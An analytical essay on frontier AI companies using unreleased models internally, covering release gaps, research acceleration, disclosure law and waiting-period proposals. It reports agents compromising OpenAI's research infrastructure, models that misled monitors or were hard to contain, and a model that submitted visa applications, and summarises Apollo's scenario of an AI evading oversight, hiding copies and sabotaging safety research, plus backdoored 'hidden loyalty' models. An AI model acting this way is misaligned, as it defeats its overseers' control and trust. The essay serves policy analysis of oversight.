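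Anthropic had also been using the model on its own work. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June, describes a March poll of 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase.

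Choosing what to do next was harder for the models. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments it had picked because the researcher had chosen badly. It showed models only the earlier work, and another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, judged their suggestions. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Staff were plainly getting a research advantage from an unreleased model, but they did not yet have the automated laboratory described in *AI 2027*.

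Anthropic was fairly open about where this could lead. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that he saw a more than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. The June report said a slowdown would probably be good if other leading developers verifiably joined, but that a company pausing alone would mainly change who was ahead. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', so that they could examine its training before any release.

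An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November that internal use doesn't make a model safe, and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. This is a change from 2022, when Anthropic's precaution was to keep Claude inside the company for safety research.

### The dates

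Each gap in the table runs from the earliest known training or internal use to the first release, except for GPT-2, whose full model was released after a small version. Dates marked with an asterisk are inferred.

| Model | Trained or in internal use | Disclosed | Released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | By February 2019* | February 2019 | Small version in February 2019, full model in November | About 9 months for the full model |
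| First Claude | Spring 2022 | Early 2023, in closed trials | March 2023 | About a year |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | February 2023 inside Bing, March under its own name | 6 to 7 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025* | July 2025 | Not under its own name | Several months planned |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By March 2026* | Late March 2026, by leak | April 2026, selected organisations | At least a week* |
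| GPT-6 Astra | By late July 2026, still in training* | By 7 August 2026* | 3 September 2026, limited at first | About 6 weeks* |

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing and adjusting it. During that time it launched ChatGPT on a weaker model. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot in February 2023 but confirmed this only in March, so the public used the model for weeks before either company announced it.

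An OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI called it an experimental research model and said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The public learned of the result almost at once but could not use the model.

Astra's date is harder to fix. OpenAI's September report shows training experiments with Astra-class models from 20 July. That day, the company shut down part of its training system after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and moved the model to more secure research environments. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noticed that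 researchers' spending on AI rose sharply in late July and guessed that staff had just got access to Astra. His guess fits the other dates but is unconfirmed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, confirms that the model had helped solve open problems in mathematics before release.

Research continued during that delay. In the week after the new restrictions, Astra-class models' share of the chips fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Holding back one model, even from a company's own researchers, may set the company back by less than the length of the delay.

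### Has the gap grown?

For models that companies went on to release, the known delays have shrunk from most of a year to weeks, which is evidence against the expectation that delays would lengthen steadily as models improved. But progress has sped up, so a delay of the same length now represents a larger gap in capability. According to Anthropic's June report, the length of software task a model can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. If the older rate applied in 2022, GPT-4's seven-month delay gave insiders a lead of one doubling. Astra's six-week delay gave them a lead of 2^(1.5/4), or about 1.3 times, so the gap between insiders and the public was smaller for Astra on this measure too. At the new rate, a seven-month delay would give insiders a lead of about 3.4 times.

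However, a table of mostly released models understates the delay, because the models that companies hold longest enter it last or never. OpenAI was already using the stronger model behind its Navier–Stokes proof when it launched Astra. Anthropic disclosed an unreleased research version of Claude on 10 August, and Mills reports that an unreleased research version helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. If these were the same model, which is uncertain, Anthropic had kept it internal for at least three months, enough time for task length to grow by a factor of about 1.7.

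The recent releases were also more restricted. GPT-4's customers got roughly the model OpenAI had tested, whereas Mythos Preview went to chosen organisations and OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. The recent gaps are longer than the table shows if they are measured to full public access.

Mills's investigation of 24 November suggests that the gap may now be widening, because her sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to make their strongest models safe enough to release. In internal tests, some models were hard to contain, and some hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Some insiders wanted companies to stop training new models. Others suggested keeping the strongest models internal and selling products built on them for business, science or mathematics, so that customers could benefit from the models without using them directly.

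Two details in her report count against the idea of a hidden AGI or superintelligence. She wrote that the internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Employees also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety. If those fears are justified, the commercial pressure to release is still strong, even for models that many staff think should stay internal.

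### Reporting on internal use

OpenAI has also told the public about internal use without releasing the models involved. In September it reported that agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays of activity for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. It published the figure to encourage "a norm of public disclosure", and argued that governments should require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. One member of the team, quoted in the LessWrong post *Research acceleration*, wrote that by default only a few frontier labs would see such progress.

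A second report followed on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) sets out the main estimates, which cover tasks that researchers handed to agents and that the agents completed without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, so better models don't necessarily explain the whole rise. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Staff credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders would want this sort of information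 to notice research becoming automated.

The reports came out within weeks of the activity they described, much sooner than we would expect if the secrecy argument were right. But OpenAI published the September figures three days after Astra's release, so no such chart was available in August, when signs of Astra's effect on research might have changed people's view of what was coming. OpenAI also chose what to measure, and readers can infer little about its single best model from an average across its agents.

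Outside assessment can partly help with that. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had seen internal evidence that the public had not, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative.

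## The dangers of secret internal use, and rules to disclose it

Public scrutiny of a model begins at release, when customers find its faults, academics test it and reporters write about it. If the company has already spent six months using the model to design its successor, the successor may have inherited the model's faults before anyone outside the company could look for them. A government that learns of an AGI a year after the company starts using it also has a year less to prepare for lost jobs and new kinds of cyberattack, and has to deal with whatever the company has built in the meantime.

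Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined the dangers of secret internal use in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The report concentrates on two: a misaligned model could work on its own successors, and a small group of people could gain power without being noticed.

### A misaligned model that builds its successor

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and researchers call it scheming if it does so covertly and strategically. Internal use gives such a model better opportunities to pursue those goals. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which never refuse a request. An AI agent doing research may need large amounts of computing power and permission to change the code that trains later models. The company also has less commercial reason to perfect the safeguards on a model that no customer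 will use.

To illustrate the danger, Stix and colleagues imagine a company telling an AI system to "improve AI R&D". At first it does very well, perhaps cutting training costs to a third, so the developers give it harder work and more freedom. It then runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective. Sometimes it gets better results by quietly working around one of them, and training reinforces the evasion along with the results. After enough rounds, it habitually avoids oversight and acquires resources, even in new tasks. By then it may be able to hide copies of itself, weaken the monitoring or sabotage the safety research that would have exposed it.

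Apollo's scenario is hypothetical, and it requires the company to miss the evasions for a long time. When Apollo published it, researchers had seen only clumsy scheming in controlled tests. In July 2026, agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, which shows that internal agents can get the kind of access Apollo worried about, but not that these agents had a lasting hidden goal.

Faster progress would make the evasions easier to miss. Apollo's report assumes that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and that an AI researcher raises this to nine times. A ninefold gain is two threefold gains, so a year of ordinary progress would take six months. The report describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. At three times the speed, efficiency would grow 27-fold in a year, and an ordinary year's progress would take four months.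 Either way, the company would replace its AI researcher with a newer one more often, and would have less time to check each one.

### Power gathered out of sight

The other danger is that a company could become too powerful in secret, even if its models are aligned. Stix and colleagues point out that outsiders have often tracked AI progress through hardware, such as new data centres and large orders of chips. If a company's models improve its algorithms fast enough, it could make enormous progress on the machines it already has. It might end up with intelligence analysis and cyberweapons as good as a state's, without voters or courts to restrain it. A company that moved many chips from customers to research might have to raise prices or slow its service, but outsiders could think of several innocent reasons for that.

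*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, develops the political side of this argument. It argues that anyone seizing a country needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep working and engineers to keep the networks running, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. Once AI can do these jobs, a would-be ruler needs fewer people to cooperate.

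The AI still has to obey the plotter. A head of government might order AI systems built to obey whoever is in charge. Someone without that authority, but with enough control over training, could build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves them when it matters. If that model then helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, including to models that the army later buys.

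Exclusive access to AGI makes a coup easier. A few executives might have a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Their opponents would have no comparable system to defend themselves with, and might not know they needed one. A long period of secret internal use would create this situation even if nobody had planned a coup.

But a system in a data centre commands no troops, which is probably the argument's weakest point. Armies automate slowly, through budgets and trials that many people see, so they are likely to depend on human soldiers for years after the first AGI. Forethought answers that plotters could hack whatever the army had automated, or develop new weapons in secret. But weapons need factories, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Rivals have also been close behind the leading company so far, which limits the advantage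 of exclusive access. A coup in the first months of a secret AGI therefore seems unlikely. The risk would grow if the secrecy lasted for years while armies handed more work to AI.

### Whether "deploy" covers internal use

Many AI rules apply when a company "deploys" a system. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union to see whether "deploying" could include internal use. In most cases they thought it could. Three bills in the US Senate counted a company as a deployer if it operated a system for itself. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defined deploying a high-risk system as using it. A Texas bill defined "deploy" as "put into effect or commercialize", which suggests that a company can deploy a system without commercializing it.

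The number of texts makes this precedent look stronger than it is. Many were only bills, and Virginia's governor had vetoed one of them. Colorado's law was about decisions that affect people's lives, such as hiring and lending, and has little bearing on a model that designs other models. Stix and colleagues offer these laws as wording that future laws could borrow, and do not ask courts to interpret them more broadly.

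Regulators in some other industries act well before a product goes on sale. An American company that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that doing so poses no unreasonable risk. The company must then keep to the quantity and the number of people exposed that it declared.

Apollo recommends that AI companies do some of this voluntarily. Companies would test a model for scheming before using it internally, limit which staff can use it and for what, and create a board and a technical team to oversee that use. They would agree on emergency plans with governments and, before internal use begins, write a system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. But they would share the card only with cleared staff and selected government agencies, so the public might still not know that the model existed.

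### What the law requires now

California has since passed a law, SB 53, that deals with internal use directly. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, defines "deploy" as making a model available to outsiders, so developers don't have to publish the required detailed report on a new model until they release it. A separate clause on internal use applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

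California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so the public doesn't see them. Developers must publish a general framework that covers how they manage risks from internal use, but it describes their procedures and need not reveal a new model. A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company that had AGI and thought it was safe could comply without telling the state that it had AGI.

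Developers must report dangerous incidents to the state sooner, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law counts a model's deception as an incident if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls outside a test and the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This is close to the scheming that Apollo describes, but a company can report only the deception it detects.

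New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, including on internal use. Developers will send the required information to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

European Union law is less clear on internal use. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models placed on the market. Its preamble excludes models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Stix and colleagues argue that the Act could still reach internal deployment, because it also covers systems supplied "for own use in the Union". Their argument is weaker for a model that only staff in San Francisco use. The phrase also comes from a definition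 that concerns AI systems, whereas the strictest duties for frontier developers concern models.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will do so. It is unclear whether this rule applies to a company that never intends to sell the model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, asks developers to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. But developers send the full report on a model to the EU's AI Office only around the time of release, and the public gets a summary at most.

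| Rules | Who receives the information | When | Does the public see it? | What an AGI in internal use would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | Only the general framework and, from 2027, anonymised incident data | A risk summary, which need not mention AGI |
| New York's RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | From 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Mostly not | Much the same as in California |
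| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European Commission and its AI Office | Notice within two weeks of the computing threshold; full report around release | A summary at most | Perhaps the notice, and little else until release |

None of these rules has a threshold for AGI. They depend on computing power, revenue, catastrophic risk or release, so a company could reach AGI without having to tell the public.

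### The White House Accord

Federal law doesn't fill the gap. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets companies give national-security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch. But VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, so it has evidently had more influence than the order provides.

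On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for legislation later. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

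The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of these commitments requires a company to disclose a model it is using internally, although an auditor might discover one.

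*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the government's task force had also told companies to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. This prompted the task force's first action. So the government learned of at least one problem because the model had reached government systems.

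### What a public report can leave out

Anthropic publishes more about its internal risks than the law requires. In October 2026, METR examined how much readers can learn from this in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

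METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read everything Anthropic had published could therefore have overestimated the monitoring. METR's partial reassurance also will not last long, because it rests on the limited capabilities of internal models, and each stronger model weakens that argument. METR was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

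This is a good reason to want independent people inside the companies as well as published reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law requiring all frontier companies to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies would also have to assess a model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block internal use as well as release.

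Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers even the best of Anthropic's current practice "woefully inadequate". He also objects that Anthropic's race to lead on safety induces others to race towards superintelligence.

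### Waiting periods

Amodei's newest proposal is a waiting period during which a company could not use a new, significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to keep companies from immediately using each new model to help develop the next.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace and satisfy investors, though Amodei said the period might get longer. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January. It used the time to move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

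*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these measures would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. The estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
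| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The later milestone is delayed more because the company has to wait again with each new model, and each wait sets research back more once AI is doing most of it. Postponing the training run by six weeks causes a much smaller delay, only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay.

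These estimates favor the proposal because they assume that the longer rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, while Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. Under that wording, a company could make many small improvements, none of them significant alone, and never have to wait. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, together with an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress.

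A waiting period also does not by itself inform the public. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has recently paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. If the pause on releases lasts, Anthropic could observe every 14-day wait and still do research with models that no customer has seen.

### Requiring release, or only scores

Patel would close that loophole by requiring public release during the wait. A company could not use a model to help build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. Patel expects this to expose alignment problems, alert governments and stop the leading company from gaining too much power.

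The obvious objection to public release is that a model that speeds up research may also help someone make a biological weapon. Patel would let companies take as long as they need to build safeguards before release. He also argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to build its own successor, because a company whose monitors can't catch a customer making a weapon can't trust them to catch thousands of agents tampering with the next model's training.

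This is only partly convincing, because the two kinds of use need different safeguards. Millions of strangers can use a public model, and a few of them will try for weeks to get around its refusals. A company can choose which of its staff use an internal model and watch what they do. A model might therefore be safe enough for 50 known researchers but not for the public. Patel's argument about misalignment is stronger, since a model that deceives its monitors is a threat whoever is using it. His rule would stop a company from treating internal use as the safe choice.

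Release also helps rivals, who can train their own models on the released model's answers (distillation). Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors can't use them to speed up their own research. This doesn't prevent distillation, because a rival can learn a lot from a model's answers about ordinary programming or mathematics. His rule would also have to specify how closely the public version must match the internal one. Otherwise a company could release a much weaker version, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

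Kokotajlo's remedy avoids most of these problems. He would have companies publish their best internal models' scores on capability tests, without giving anyone access to the models. Criminals can't use a score, and rivals can't train on it. Rivals would learn from a high score what is possible, which could encourage them to spend more or try harder to steal the model. But OpenAI and Anthropic already give rivals this kind of information when they announce mathematical results from unreleased models. Publishing scores would mostly help people who can't learn this by spying, including legislators and voters.

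A company could understate its model's abilities by picking tests that the model does badly on, or by reporting scores from an earlier version. Embedded evaluators could check for this if they were free to publish what they found. METR's experience with redactions suggests that the law would have to guarantee that freedom.
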